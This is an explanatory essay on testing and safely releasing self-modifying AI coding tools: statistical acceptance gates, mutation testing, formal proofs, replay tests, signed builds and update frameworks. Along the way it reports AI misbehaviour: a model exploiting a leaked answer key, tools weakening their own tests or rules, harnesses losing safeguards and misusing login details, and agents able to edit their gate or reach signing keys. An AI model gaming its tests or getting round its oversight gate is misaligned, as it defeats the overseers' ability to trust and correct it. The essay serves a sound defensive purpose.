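Reviewers can find many more bugs when they know what the software is supposed to do. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test with 21 old bugs from four open-source projects. In each, the software broke a rule it was supposed to follow. Claude Mythos 5 found 11 when given only the source code, and 20 when the researchers also told it the rule. A reviewer who sees only the code has to guess the intended behaviour from it, so a consistent mistake looks intentional. For the version function, telling the reviewer that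 2.10 comes after 2.9 would probably be enough to reveal the bug.

It therefore makes sense to show a reviewer the requirements but not the author's reasoning. Song found no clear benefit from showing reviewers the original request, but a request is usually much vaguer than the exact rule the code breaks.

Newer models are better reviewers. In the same bug test, given only the source code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. The newer models probably remembered some of the bugs from their training, but of the nine that no model recognised, Mythos 5.2 found five and Sonnet 4.5 none. Anthropic also found that Opus 4.7 caught the Claude Code bug that Opus 4.6 had missed.

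According to *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), model reviewers also tend to over-criticise correct code, and more elaborate prompts can make this worse. In an automatic loop, the coding tool may then change code that was already right, so a company should count false alarms as well as missed faults.

### Breaking the code to test the tests

Mutation testing measures how much a team's tests check, without relying on the judgement of whoever wrote them. A program makes one small change to the code at a time, such as replacing `>` with `<` or deleting a line, and runs the tests on each altered copy. If the tests fail on 850 copies out of 1,000, the other 150 point to behaviour that no test checks, apart from the few changes that don't affect what the code does.

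Replacing `>` with `<` in the version function makes the test fail, as it should. Replacing it with `>=` doesn't, because the test never compares a version with itself. An updater with the `>=` fault might install the same version repeatedly.

Mutation testing can't reveal a wrong expectation, though. If one of the altered copies correctly put 2.10 after 2.9, the mistaken test would fail on it, and that failure would count as a caught fault. The trivial program in Guo and colleagues' experiment was a crude check of the same kind, which could expose tests that accept anything but not tests that measure the wrong thing.

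A company could also test its automated reviewer by planting known faults in the changes it reads and counting how many the reviewer reports. In Song's experiment, even the better of the two single reviews found fewer than half of the faults. The company would have to keep the planted faults from reaching users.

### Replaying real failures

Failures that users run into make good tests because the tool didn't choose them. To replay a failure, the team saves the request, the settings and the project as it was when the tool failed, then gives each candidate the same job. The team must remove the project's later history, or a capable model may find the fix there, as Sonnet 4.5 found the leaked answer key.

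A program should judge the result wherever possible. In the test with 21 old bugs, a model got credit only if it produced an input on which the faulty and the repaired software behaved differently, however persuasive its explanation was.

The maintainer of KubeStellar Console runs the project alone with coding agents. In an article for the CNCF, a foundation that hosts open-source infrastructure projects, he says that when something fails, he asks the agent "Why didn't you catch this?" instead of just asking for a fix. He usually gets a new test or rule that blocks similar failures. This is one person's account without a comparison. The agent also still writes the test, so someone should check that the test fails on the old code and passes on the repaired code.

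He also lost three days to a test that passed only about 85% of the time because it didn't wait properly for an animation to finish. The test blocked good changes at random and let weak ones through. Ten such tests would together block about 80% of good changes. People soon learn to rerun failed tests until they pass, and then an intermittent fault will usually get through.

Replays cover only faults that have already happened. The wrong time limit or the missing line in an edit command has to cause a problem for a user before it can become a test.

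### Machine-checked proofs

A proof covers every case its statement describes, including those nobody thought to test. An engineer writes in a formal language what the program must do, and the tool supplies a proof that the program does it. A small program called the kernel then checks each step.

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this suits language models well, because it doesn't matter if they invent nonsense. The kernel rejects an invalid proof, however persuasive the comments in it, and the model has to try again. The kernel can also check proofs that nobody could read. In November 2026 the kernel of Lean, a language for writing proofs, checked a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that was about 17 million lines long. Programmers have written versions of that kernel in several languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points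 out that a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. Knight and Leveson's result is a reason for some caution even here, but a kernel is small and follows exact rules, so its programmers are less likely to share a misunderstanding.

Proving properties of ordinary software used to take experts years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem published proofs by Claude that cover 123 open-source libraries. They started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which run a program on many random inputs to try to make it crash. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved that no input under 64 MB can cause a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion in 239 of these test programs. The work took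 a few weeks, and Claude fixed bugs it found along the way.

Because the fuzz tests already existed, Claude didn't get to choose an easy goal.

The proofs leave out a lot. They assume a program that does one thing at a time, has a fixed amount of memory, and runs on a model of Linux and a RISC-V processor, a type of processor few laptops have. They cover only the parts of each library that the test programs use. A program can also give a wrong answer without crashing, as the version function does.

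A compression program written in Lean shows where bugs can remain after a proof. Its main theorem states that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original. The blog post *log who watches the watchers* describes how a Claude agent ran more than 105 million random tests on the program and found two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered. One let an attacker stall the program. The other was in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that the proved code runs on. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the program compresses anything, since a pair of functions that simply copied the data would satisfy it.

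Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* reports a similar pattern over ten years of work on cryptographic software. Bugs kept turning up in the unproved code surrounding the proved parts, such as the code that connects a library to a particular system, while large proved parts stayed free of them. Proofs do catch bugs that reviewers overlook, though. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes bugs in blockchain software that formal proof found after Claude Opus 4.8 had missed them.

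Most of what a coding tool does has no formal specification, but proofs could cover some of the small parts that do the most damage when they fail. An engineer could require a proof that the edit command leaves every line outside the edited passage unchanged, or that the permission check never allows a forbidden command. The kernel would recheck the proof for every candidate, and a change that broke the rule would stop the release.

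The engineer should write that rule, or at least read it. If the tool also wrote the rule, it could wrongly require versions to be compared as decimals and prove that its function does so, and the kernel would accept the proof. The rule also has to be stored where the tool can't edit it, because the tool could weaken it as easily as it could raise a time limit in a test.

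## How much evidence a new version needs

A tool can't rig its score on a sealed test, but the score still depends partly on luck. Suppose a candidate is exactly as good as the current version, and the two get different results on 50 of 500 tasks. Each of those 50 is like a coin toss, so the candidate will score higher about 44% of the time. A gate that accepts any higher score would therefore let through nearly half of the changes that make the tool no better or worse.

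In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) gave a gate of this kind edits that changed nothing, and it accepted 36% of them. In a controlled test in *PACE* (2026), 30% to 42% of the changes such a gate accepted were not real improvements. Two statistical rules accepted only the one real improvement.

### Lonkar's acceptance rule

Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a stricter rule called Evidence-Governed Evolution:

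1. Freeze the candidate. If anyone changes it afterwards, it counts as a new candidate.
2. Draw fresh tasks that nobody used to build or tune the candidate, and run both versions on the same tasks.
3. Require a meaningful gain over the current version on at least one aim chosen in advance.
4. Allow only a small, fixed loss on each protected ability, measured against an older reference version.
5. Reject the candidate if it fails any mandatory check, however high its scores.

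A candidate that passes goes on to a canary release.

For a coding tool, the aim might be to increase the share of bugs it fixes in a test set by at least five percentage points. A protected ability might be editing large files without damaging them, with a permitted loss of one percentage point. A mandatory check might be that the harness never runs a command the user has forbidden. A candidate that runs one forbidden command is rejected, even if it improves the share of bugs fixed by 20 percentage points.

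The measured gain has to exceed the minimum by enough to rule out luck. On the chosen aim, a candidate passes if

*d* − √(2 ln(1/*e*) / *n*) − *b* ≥ *δ*

Here *d* is the average difference in score over *n* tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *δ* is the minimum gain. The square root is an allowance for luck, which shrinks as *n* grows. The chance of error the company accepts in that allowance is *e*. For a protected ability, the right-hand side is −*ε*, where *ε* is the largest permitted loss.

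The term *b* allows for bias in the judge. A language model that scores the work may overrate a candidate that merely explains itself better. Lonkar proposes scoring a separate sample of tasks twice, once with the usual judge and once with a more reliable procedure, such as a panel of people. The company then subtracts a cautious estimate of how much the judge overrates the candidate. It has to repeat this calibration for every candidate, because each one may affect the judge differently.

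Lonkar tested the rule only in simulation. In one set of 3,000 simulated campaigns, each with ten candidates, the judge overrated every candidate by 0.25. The gate accepted at least one harmful candidate in 2,997 campaigns without calibration and in none with it. But in another simulation, the calibration sample showed a bias of only 0.05 when the true bias was 0.25, and the calibrated gate accepted a harmful candidate in all 3,000 campaigns. The correction can be useless if the calibration tasks differ from the test tasks.

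### How many test cases the rule needs

Lonkar also works out how many tasks will give a good candidate a high chance of passing:

*n* ≥ 8 ln(1/*e*) / (*λ*²*g*²)

*m* ≥ 32 ln(1/*e*) / ((1 − *λ*)²*g*²)

The main test needs *n* tasks and the calibration sample needs *m*. The margin *g* is how far the candidate's true result lies above the pass mark, and *λ* divides that margin between luck in the main test and uncertainty about the judge. The permitted error is

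*e* = 3*α* / (*π*²*j*²*R*)

where *α* is the total chance of ever accepting a candidate that breaks the statistical requirements, *R* is the number of tests per candidate, and *j* is the candidate's place in the sequence. Because of the *j*², each new candidate faces a stricter test than the one before. The chances of error then add up to no more than *α*, even if the company goes on testing candidates forever.

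This example uses *α* = 0.05, one aim and one protected ability (*R* = 2), a margin of ten points (*g* = 0.10) and *λ* = 0.5. For the first candidate, *e* is 0.0076 and ln(1/*e*) is 4.88, so *n* is 8 × 4.88 / (0.25 × 0.01), or about 15,600.

| Candidate | Main test | Calibration sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 15,600 | 62,500 |
| 10th | 30,400 | 121,400 |
| 50th | 40,700 | 162,600 |

These figures are for each of the two tests, so the company needs twice as many tasks if the same tasks can't test both the aim and the protected ability. They also assume a very good candidate, one that is really 15 points better than the current version (the minimum gain of five points plus a margin of ten). With a margin of five points, every figure in the table would be four times as large.

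Calibration is the least practical part. If a person needed ten minutes to grade each task, grading the first candidate's sample would take about 10,400 hours, or five years of full-time work. A company can avoid this when a program can grade the task, for instance by checking whether a repaired function gives the right output. If that program is the reference procedure, there is no judge's bias to estimate. Setting *λ* to 1 then reduces the main test to about 3,900 tasks for the first candidate and 7,600 for the tenth.

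The formula is also conservative because it allows for the widest possible spread of scores. Successive releases of one tool usually get the same result on most tasks, and a test that accounts for this can use fewer tasks. Lonkar notes that such methods exist but need their own justification.

### What a 500-task benchmark can certify

With 500 tasks, Lonkar's allowance for luck is 14 points for the first candidate and 19 for the tenth, even with a perfect judge. To prove a gain of at least five points, the first candidate would have to score 19 points higher than the current version. To prove that it had lost no more than two points on a protected ability, it would have to score 12 points above the reference, which a candidate only as good as the reference would almost never do.

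An ordinary paired test extracts more information from the same 500 tasks. It compares the versions only on tasks where one succeeds and the other fails. Suppose the candidate alone succeeds on 28 tasks and the current version alone succeeds on 12. Two equally good versions would produce a split at least this favourable to the candidate less than 1% of the time, so this result is good evidence of an improvement. If the two versions disagree on about 10% of tasks, the test will detect a true gain of 3.5 percentage points on a 500-task benchmark about four times in five.

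That is enough to confirm one substantial improvement, but not to rule out a small regression. Showing that an equally good candidate is less than one point worse would take about 6,200 tasks, again assuming 10% disagreement and an 80% chance of success. Rare accidents are even harder to rule out. If a candidate damages no files in 500 tasks, its true rate of damage could still be as high as 0.6% at 95% confidence. For a tool that handles a million tasks a day, that rate would mean 6,000 tasks a day with damaged files. An average score can't show whether such accidents are rare enough, so testing for them belongs among the mandatory checks.

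The tasks also have to be independent. If 500 tasks come from a dozen projects, a tool may succeed or fail on many of them together, so the benchmark provides less evidence than 500 independent tasks would.

A benchmark loses some of its value each time a company uses it. *SAGE* (2026) proposes a gate based on a paired test, but acknowledges that its limit on errors, 5% or whatever the user sets, applies to one comparison and not to a series of them on the same tasks. If a company tests 50 worthless candidates, each with an independent 5% chance of passing, it has a 92% chance of accepting at least one. Reusing the tasks makes this worse, because the tool's makers learn which kinds of change score well on them.

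### How small losses add up

If a test compares each release only with its predecessor and allows a loss of one percentage point, a tool that starts by solving 80% of its tasks could fall to 30% after fifty releases without failing the test. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) points out that medical software has the same problem. In 2021, Jean Feng and colleagues studied it under the name "bio-creep" in diagnostic programs whose updates win approval by being nearly as good as an approved version.

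Lonkar's rule prevents this by comparing protected abilities with those of a fixed reference version. If version 1 is the reference and the permitted loss is one point, version 51 can be at most one point worse than version 1, barring a statistical error.

A reference eventually becomes outdated, for example when it can't run on a new operating system. The company then needs a separate test of the new reference against the old one, with fresh tasks and its own share of the error budget. If *Q* is the true score on a protected ability, A₀ is the original reference and A is any version accepted after *K* changes of reference, then

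*Q*(A) − *Q*(A₀) ≥ −(*ε* + *ρ*₁ + *ρ*₂ + … + *ρ*ₖ)

where each *ρ* is the loss permitted at one change of reference. Over fifty releases with a new reference after every ten, there are four changes. If each permits a loss of one point, the last release can be at most five points worse than the original, instead of fifty. The bound applies only to abilities that the company measures, and only if the kind of task stays the same throughout.

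A company can also replay its whole collection of past failures. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, September 2026) proposes this for agents that write new rules for themselves. Each new rule has to improve the result on the failure that prompted it without making other replayed cases noticeably worse. A further check reruns the whole collection with all the accepted rules in force, and fails if any score on any case drops by 0.05 or more.

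The replay gate rejected 383 proposed rules in the experiments. Of these, 211 had fixed the reported bug but broken something that used to work. A gate that checked only whether the bug was gone would have accepted all 211. The true number of damaging rules was probably higher, because the replay gate tested each proposal on at most two protected cases.

Replay didn't prevent every decline. In one run, the agent's advantage over an unmodified copy fell from +0.017 in the first quarter of the tasks to −0.016 in the last, while its active rules grew from 13 to 70. Each rule had passed by itself. Tayebati and colleagues explain that the full replay covered only recorded failures, tested for large drops in single cases, and might not have reproduced the effect of searching through so many rules. A small loss spread over many ordinary tasks could therefore go unnoticed. Regular comparisons with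 a fixed reference on fresh tasks would be more likely to detect it, if the sample were large enough.

### Safeguards that seem unnecessary

A new version can lose a safeguard without affecting any score at first. A harness might protect a user's files with an instruction in the prompt, a permission check and a confirmation question. While the permission check works, deleting the instruction has no visible effect. A gate may approve that deletion and later the removal of the question, leaving only the permission check to protect the files.

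So and colleagues tested this on agents with four overlapping safety rules, mostly by proposing to delete one rule at a time. In one set of tasks, the rules kept an assistant from using another person's login details. A gate that accepted any higher score left five of six harnesses unprotected after eight rounds. A gate that required a statistically significant gain left none unprotected, because deleting a rule in these tasks rarely changed the score much.

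The significance test failed when a safety rule substantially lowered the success rate. In a second set of tasks, one rule made the agent ask an owner before deleting data, and the owner sometimes didn't answer. When this lowered the success rate by 15 points, all six harnesses kept the rule under a gate that used 20 tasks per decision, but all six lost it under a gate that used 40. The larger test was better at detecting the gain from removing the rule, so it approved the removal more often. More evidence makes a gate more accurate about what it measures, which is dangerous if it doesn't measure safety.

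Testing for harm didn't fully solve the problem either. One harness that had passed a harm check at every step misused login details in 2.5% of runs with its usual model, but in 57.5% with a weaker one. According to So and colleagues, a gate could preserve the safeguards by making the safety text read-only, or by checking that a candidate remained safe with any one safeguard removed. For a coding tool that may switch models between releases, making the text read-only is simpler.

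### The Statistical Gödel Machine

Lonkar's rule is one of several that limit errors over a whole series of candidates. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. Wu and colleagues replace the proof with statistical evidence. Their Statistical Gödel Machine limits the chance of *ever* accepting a change that isn't an improvement, including one that makes no difference.

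If the total permitted chance is *δ*, one way to divide it is to give the *k*th candidate

*α*ₖ = *δ* / (*k*(*k* + 1))

With *δ* = 5%, the first candidate gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. These shares never add up to more than 5%.

One version of the test works like a series of bets on the candidate. It starts with one unit of play money and stakes a fifth of the current total on each task. A win for the candidate therefore multiplies the total by 1.2, a win for the current version multiplies it by 0.8, and a tie leaves it unchanged. If the candidate is no better, the chance of the total ever reaching 1/*α*ₖ is at most *α*ₖ, so the gate can check the total during the test and stop as soon as it reaches that threshold. The first candidate needs 40 units, which would take 21 straight wins, and the tenth needs 2,200, which would take 43.

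The stricter tests reject many good changes. In a simulation where a candidate was better by 0.10 on a scale from −1 to 1, this test accepted it 28.7% of the time at a fixed 5% level but only 4.6% of the time at the stricter level used for the tenth candidate. Even the best possible test using the same 512 observations would have accepted it 14.6% of the time at that stricter level.

Wu and colleagues report mixed results. In one experiment, a program repeatedly adjusted a setting in a numerical method. A gate based on a quick eight-task comparison accepted at least one non-improvement in 76.5% of 2,000 runs, while the Statistical Gödel Machine accepted none. The final success rate rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, but this took nearly nine times as many evaluations. Testing each candidate separately at the 5% level worked just as well and took slightly fewer evaluations. In simulated runs, the Statistical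 Gödel Machine's stricter rule accepted fewer non-improvements than separate tests did, but nearly all the difference came from harmless changes, and the stricter rule produced less total improvement.

Wu and colleagues also tried the rule on an image classifier, drawing 25,000 random tests for each candidate from a fixed pool. The first candidate gained 11.9 points and passed. The second was trained from the first, did no better, and failed. The procedure can therefore run on a real learning system, but two decisions give little evidence about its error rate. Wu and colleagues now treat their earlier, longer runs as exploratory because the surviving records are not enough to establish that the accepted changes had passed a valid test.

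### TRUST

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, accept some mistakes in order to keep more improvements. Their rule, TRUST, limits the expected share of accepted updates that are unacceptably worse than the version they replace:

E[*F* / max(*A*, 1)] ≤ *q*

Here E means the average over possible runs, *A* is the number of accepted updates, and *F* is the number of those that lost at least a tolerated amount *ε*. If a company accepts 20 updates and two of them count toward *F*, the share is 2/20, or 10%. The Statistical Gödel Machine would count the same history as a failure after the first of those two updates.

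TRUST also tests candidates by betting, but each accepted update allows a less strict test for the next one. A language model can give promising candidates a larger share of the error budget. The guarantee doesn't depend on the model's judgement, because the model can only divide a fixed total.

Gao and colleagues compared five gates on two question-answering benchmarks and one coding benchmark, using two models. Each run had 30 rounds and a pool of 200 validation tasks. The table shows averages over all six combinations of benchmark and model. SGM stands for the Statistical Gödel Machine, which was run with two different statistical tests.

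| Gate | Accepted updates that were no improvement | Improving candidates accepted | Final gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any higher score | 45.6% | 50.6% | 23.6 |
| PACE | 1.1% | 8.4% | 22.4 |
| SGM, Bernstein test | none accepted | 0% | 0 |
| SGM, Hoeffding test | 0% | 0.6% | 2.8 |
| TRUST | 2.8% | 14.3% | 24.8 |

SGM with the Hoeffding test accepted three updates in 30 runs. The small number of tasks explains much of this. With 200 tasks, a Hoeffding test at the 2.5% level accepts an update only if its measured gain is more than 19 points. The betting test or a paired test might have done better.

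TRUST still rejected about 86% of the real improvements. It did well anyway because a few large gains accounted for most of the progress. Its lead over the gate that accepted any higher score is too small to be sure of, but its runs were much steadier. The largest drop from an earlier high averaged 0.05 points with TRUST and 5 points with the other gate. Steadiness matters more than the final score for a self-hosting tool, because even a temporarily bad version may write part of the next one.

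The formal guarantee is weaker than these results. Gao and colleagues set *q* to 30% and *ε* to ten points, so the theorem allows up to 30% of accepted updates, on average, to lose ten points or more. It also assumes a limit on the bias from reusing validation tasks, and they give no way to measure that limit. TRUST compares each candidate only with its predecessor, so ten accepted updates could each lose nine points without breaking the rule, and a company that used TRUST for a coding tool would still need a fixed baseline for comparison.

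### Whether a perfect gate is possible

Two theoretical papers claim limits that careful engineering cannot remove. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) considers a gate that sorts changes into safe and unsafe by their measured features, when some safe and unsafe changes look alike. To keep the total risk finite, the gate has to become stricter over time. If its chance of accepting an unsafe change at step *n* falls in proportion to 1/*n*ᵖ, with *p* greater than 1, its chances of accepting safe changes also add up to a finite total, so improvement eventually stops.

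For a fixed number of changes *N* and a total risk *B*, the most safe changes such a gate can accept is

*U* = *N* × Φ(Φ⁻¹(*B*/*N*) + Δ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Δ measures how well the features separate safe changes from unsafe ones. With *N* = 1,000,000, *B* = 1 and Δ = 1, the limit is about 87. Scrivens compares this with 500,000 for a gate that accepts a change only after proving it safe, assuming that it can prove half of the safe ones.

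Scrivens assumes that the system improves through continuous changes to numerical parameters, such as a model's weights. Source code changes in discrete steps, since an edit either deletes a line or leaves it in. Scrivens says the results may not hold for discrete changes, so they may not apply to edits to a coding tool's harness. They are more relevant when a company retrains the model.

A similar problem can still arise with code. The central inequality applies even when changes aren't continuous, as long as safe and unsafe changes overlap in what the gate can observe. The sealed test described earlier passes 95% of good candidates and 20% of bad ones, so a gate that relies only on this test can be at most 4.75 times as likely to accept a good candidate as a bad one. If its probabilities of accepting bad candidates must sum to at most 1, its probabilities of accepting good ones can sum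 to at most 4.75. A second, independent test of the same quality would raise that limit to about 23.

The limit therefore depends on how much evidence the gate has about each change. Wu and colleagues prove a related result, that a gate with a fixed error budget and a fixed limit on the evidence per candidate accepts only finitely many changes. Neither result rules out continued changes by a company that gathers more evidence per candidate over time. The sums above also treat every candidate as bad. If only one in a hundred is, the actual risk is a hundredth as large.

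Scrivens's proof-based gate doesn't carry over easily to code either. It accepts any set of parameters close enough to one already known to be safe. Programs have no comparable measure of closeness, because a change as small as replacing `<` with `>` can reverse a permission check. The nearest equivalent is a machine-checked proof that the program follows a particular rule.

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove a limit that does cover source code. If candidates may be arbitrary programs, no automatic gate that always finishes can accept every real improvement and nothing else. For any proposed gate, they construct a program that runs the gate on its own code, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so the gate's decision is always wrong for that program.

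Adding randomness to the gate doesn't help if it must still be right at least two-thirds of the time on every candidate. Keeping the gate secret makes the troublesome program harder to write, but the program still exists. The theorem doesn't apply to a gate that consults a person.

This is a worst-case result about all possible programs, and it rules out only a gate that never makes either kind of mistake. A company can avoid bad acceptances by rejecting many good candidates, as the statistical rules do. The problem also disappears if the company cares only about what a program does within a fixed time and considers a limited number of candidates, because the gate can then run them all and compare the results.

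But a time limit can cause drift. Moser and colleagues give an example that involves no trickery. Suppose a tool can solve all 100 tasks in a test, but takes longer than the time limit on each, so its measured score is 0. Each update makes one task fast enough to count and breaks another. After 50 updates, each of which looked like an improvement, the measured score has risen to 50, while the number of tasks the tool can solve has fallen from 100 to 50. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the test with a much longer time limit, which would reveal the lost tasks.

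### A gate that the tool cannot edit

All these rules depend on the gate applying them as written. Wu and colleagues therefore keep the scoring program, the test data, the acceptance rule and the record of the error budget out of the candidate's reach.

In *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, Soni (2026) describes a system in which engineers write the acceptance tests for a new feature before they build it. Each release has to pass these tests and those from earlier releases, and the suite grew from 122 tests to 563 over the releases Soni describes. The program that proposes improvements can't change the criteria for accepting them. An earlier version could adjust only its own safety policy, and its proposals used a format that couldn't refer to the evaluation system. It could make the policy stricter on its own, but a person had to approve any change that loosened it.

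Soni also tests the checker with deliberately broken designs. One lets an action bypass the permission system, and another lets the program edit its own gate. If the checker misses any of them, the release fails. Without these tests, a checker that approves everything would look the same as a working checker that had found nothing wrong.

In a trial with a small language model, the gate accepted a new strategy that raised accuracy from 20% to 70%. It rejected one candidate that only made the model more confident and another that lowered accuracy. This was a single trial, and Soni designed the system, wrote the tests and reported the results. The formal checks cover simplified models with at most 291 possible states, so they don't prove that the full program has no other way to reach its gate.

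A coding tool would need stronger barriers than most programs, because its normal work is editing files and running commands. The company could keep the gate in a separate repository and run it on a machine the tool has no password for. Engineers will sometimes need to change the gate, and they can make mistakes. Before using the changed gate, they can run it on known bad versions and check that it still rejects every one.

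## What a signed build proves

An acceptance gate tests one particular file, but the file users download may differ. An attacker may have replaced the file on the download server, or the company may have repackaged the program after testing it. Hashes and digital signatures let a user's computer confirm that it has the file the company released.

### Hashes, signatures and manifests

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, called a hash, that works as the file's fingerprint. Programmers usually write the hash from SHA-256, a common hash function, as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single byte gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash.

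With each Claude Code release, Anthropic publishes a manifest, a small file that lists a SHA-256 checksum of the compiled program for each platform, such as Windows. Users can detect a damaged download by computing the checksum of their copy and comparing it with the one in the manifest. However, an attacker who controls the server can replace both the program and its checksum.

A digital signature prevents that. The company creates a linked pair of keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the other. Its software uses the private key to compute a signature from the manifest. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the manifest, but can't use that key to sign a different manifest. A single signature protects every program on the list, because an altered program no longer matches its checksum and an altered checksum no longer matches the signature.

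Anthropic has signed its manifests since version 2.1.89. Before relying on a signature, users have to compare the public key's fingerprint with the one in Anthropic's documentation, since an attacker could supply a false key along with a false manifest. On macOS and Windows, the program file also contains its own signature. The Linux file doesn't, so Linux users rely on the manifest or on their package manager, which checks a signature automatically.

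A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed this exact manifest. It doesn't show who wrote the code or whether it is any good. Claude Code 2.1.181, the first release on the rewritten Bun, had a signed manifest, and the signature would have been valid even if the rewrite had failed every test.

### What an updater should check

Suppose version 48 of a coding tool finds an update on the company's server. It should make five checks before installing anything.

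| Check | What a pass proves | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Someone with the release key signed this manifest | A thief may have the key |
| Expiry date | The manifest is still within its permitted lifetime | The company may have published a newer one since |
| Version number | The release is newer than the installed one | The newer release may be worse |
| Hash and size | The file is the one in the manifest | The company may have listed the wrong file |
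| Provenance | The expected system built the file from the expected source | The source may contain faults |

The updater has to check the signature first, because an attacker could have written anything in an unsigned manifest. The size listed in the manifest lets the updater stop a download that never ends.

Anthropic's instructions for checking a release by hand cover the signature and the hash. Claude Code also has a setting for the lowest version its updater may install, and an organisation can enforce this setting for all its users. A company that wants to return to an older version has to take such limits into account.

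In a self-hosting tool, the updater is part of the program that the tool rewrites. An updater that skips the signature check is more dangerous than one that misreads version numbers, because it works normally until somebody attacks it. A company can test for this by offering each candidate's updater several bad releases, such as one with an altered byte, one with an expired manifest and one with an older version number. The updater should refuse them all, and the tests should be sealed.

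### Tracing a file back to its source

An engineer could add an unreviewed change to a release, build it on a laptop and sign it with the company's real key. The signature and hash would both be valid, but neither would show how the file was built. Provenance adds that information in a signed record of which system built the file, what steps it followed and what source it used.

The main standard for such records is SLSA (pronounced "salsa"), short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts. SLSA (2025) announced the current version, 1.2, in November 2025. SLSA defines three levels for builds:

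- At level 1, a record exists. It helps to catch mistakes, such as building from the wrong copy of the source, but is easy to forge.
- At level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs the record, so nobody can alter the file afterwards without detection.
- At level 3, the service also prevents builds from influencing one another and keeps the signing key away from the steps that a project's developers control.

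The attack on the software company SolarWinds shows why the build service itself needs protection. Attackers broke into the company's build system and added harmful code during each build. As with Thompson's compiler, a reviewer who read only the source would have missed it.

SLSA recommends writing these records in the format of in-toto, a framework for describing each step in making software. Other steps can have signed records too. A company's acceptance gate could sign a statement containing the candidate's hash and the test result, and the release system could reject any file without a statement matching its hash. This would stop the company from testing one build and shipping another, which matters because one of the Bun rewrite's faults appeared only in release builds.

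Sigstore reduces the risk of storing a signing key for years. A build job proves its identity to Sigstore, receives a certificate that lasts only minutes, signs the file and discards the key. A public log records the signature. Anyone checking the file can then require that a particular build job signed it. SLSA's blog describes Fritoto, a working joke program that certifies whether software was built on a Friday. Its release process first checks that the source has a record signed through Sigstore by one named job.

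All of these records depend on an honest build service, and reproducible builds are a way to check it. If two independent systems build the same source and get identical files, an attacker would have had to tamper with both in the same way. According to SLSA, this doesn't help with bad source code or dependencies, and two systems that run the same build software may share a weakness. SLSA therefore treats reproducible builds as optional. Reproducible builds are harder for closed-source tools, because the company has to show its source to outsiders or run several independent build systems itself.

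### Old versions, withheld updates and stolen keys

A signature stays valid after a company finds a fault in the release. If version 48 damages files and version 49 fixes the problem, an attacker can still offer version 48 with its genuine signature. An attacker can also hide version 49, so that users of version 48 think they are up to date.

The Update Framework (TUF) is a specification for update systems that resist attacks and limit the damage from a stolen key. It grew out of work by Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel, who had found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers. TUF divides the authority to release software among four roles, each with its own keys.

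The last column of this table gives the longest lifetime that Morphir's *Tool release metadata v1* recommends for each role's file. Morphir is an open-source project whose tools follow version 1.0.36 of TUF.

| Role | What it signs | Where TUF keeps the key | Longest lifetime at Morphir |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys that each role may use | Offline | 366 days |
| Targets | The hashes and sizes of the release files | Offline | 30 days |
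| Snapshot | The current version numbers of the targets files | Offline | 7 days |
| Timestamp | The version number and hash of the current snapshot | Online | 24 hours |

An updater works through these files in order:

1. It starts with a root file that came with the program, and fetches any newer root files one version at a time.
2. It downloads the timestamp file and checks the signature, version number and expiry date.
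3. It downloads the snapshot that the timestamp file describes, and stops if any version number in it is lower than before.
4. It downloads the targets file that the snapshot lists, which gives the hash and size of the new release.
5. It downloads the release and checks both.

Step 3 blocks old versions because the updater stores the highest version numbers it has accepted. The expiry dates expose withheld updates. An attacker who controls the network can keep sending yesterday's files, but with Morphir's limits the timestamp file expires within 24 hours. TUF can't deliver the new version in that case, but the updater will detect that something is wrong.

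The timestamp key has to be online because a program uses it every day, so it is the easiest to steal. The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* gives this as a reason for keeping the snapshot key separate. A thief with only the timestamp key could hide new releases until the current snapshot expires, at most seven days under Morphir's limits. To make users install a harmful program, the thief would also need the snapshot and targets keys.

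Each role can also require several signatures. Suppose three people each hold a root key and two must sign. If each key has an independent 1% chance of theft in a year, the chance that a thief gets at least two is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%, compared with 1% for a single key. The company can also keep signing if it loses one key. But if all three keys are on one laptop, a thief can get them all by stealing it.

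To replace a stolen root key, the company publishes a new root file with enough signatures from both the old set of keys and the new one. Computers that have missed several changes can catch up by checking each new root file in order. This method fails if attackers have enough root keys to sign a root file on their own. The company then has to deliver a new root file some other way, and TUF advises assuming that the attackers have already taken over users' machines.

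The code that makes these checks can also have bugs. The Go Vulnerability Database's *GO-2026-4349* (2026) records that go-tuf, a Go implementation of TUF, did not properly validate the required number of signatures for some roles. Version 2.3.1 fixed the problem. Developers who include TUF in a tool should therefore test the tool's updater with a file that is one signature short.

### Whether the agent can reach the release key

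None of these checks protects users from an agent that can sign any build. An agent can reach any key or password on the machine where it runs, so the company should keep release keys on a separate system that the agent can't log in to.

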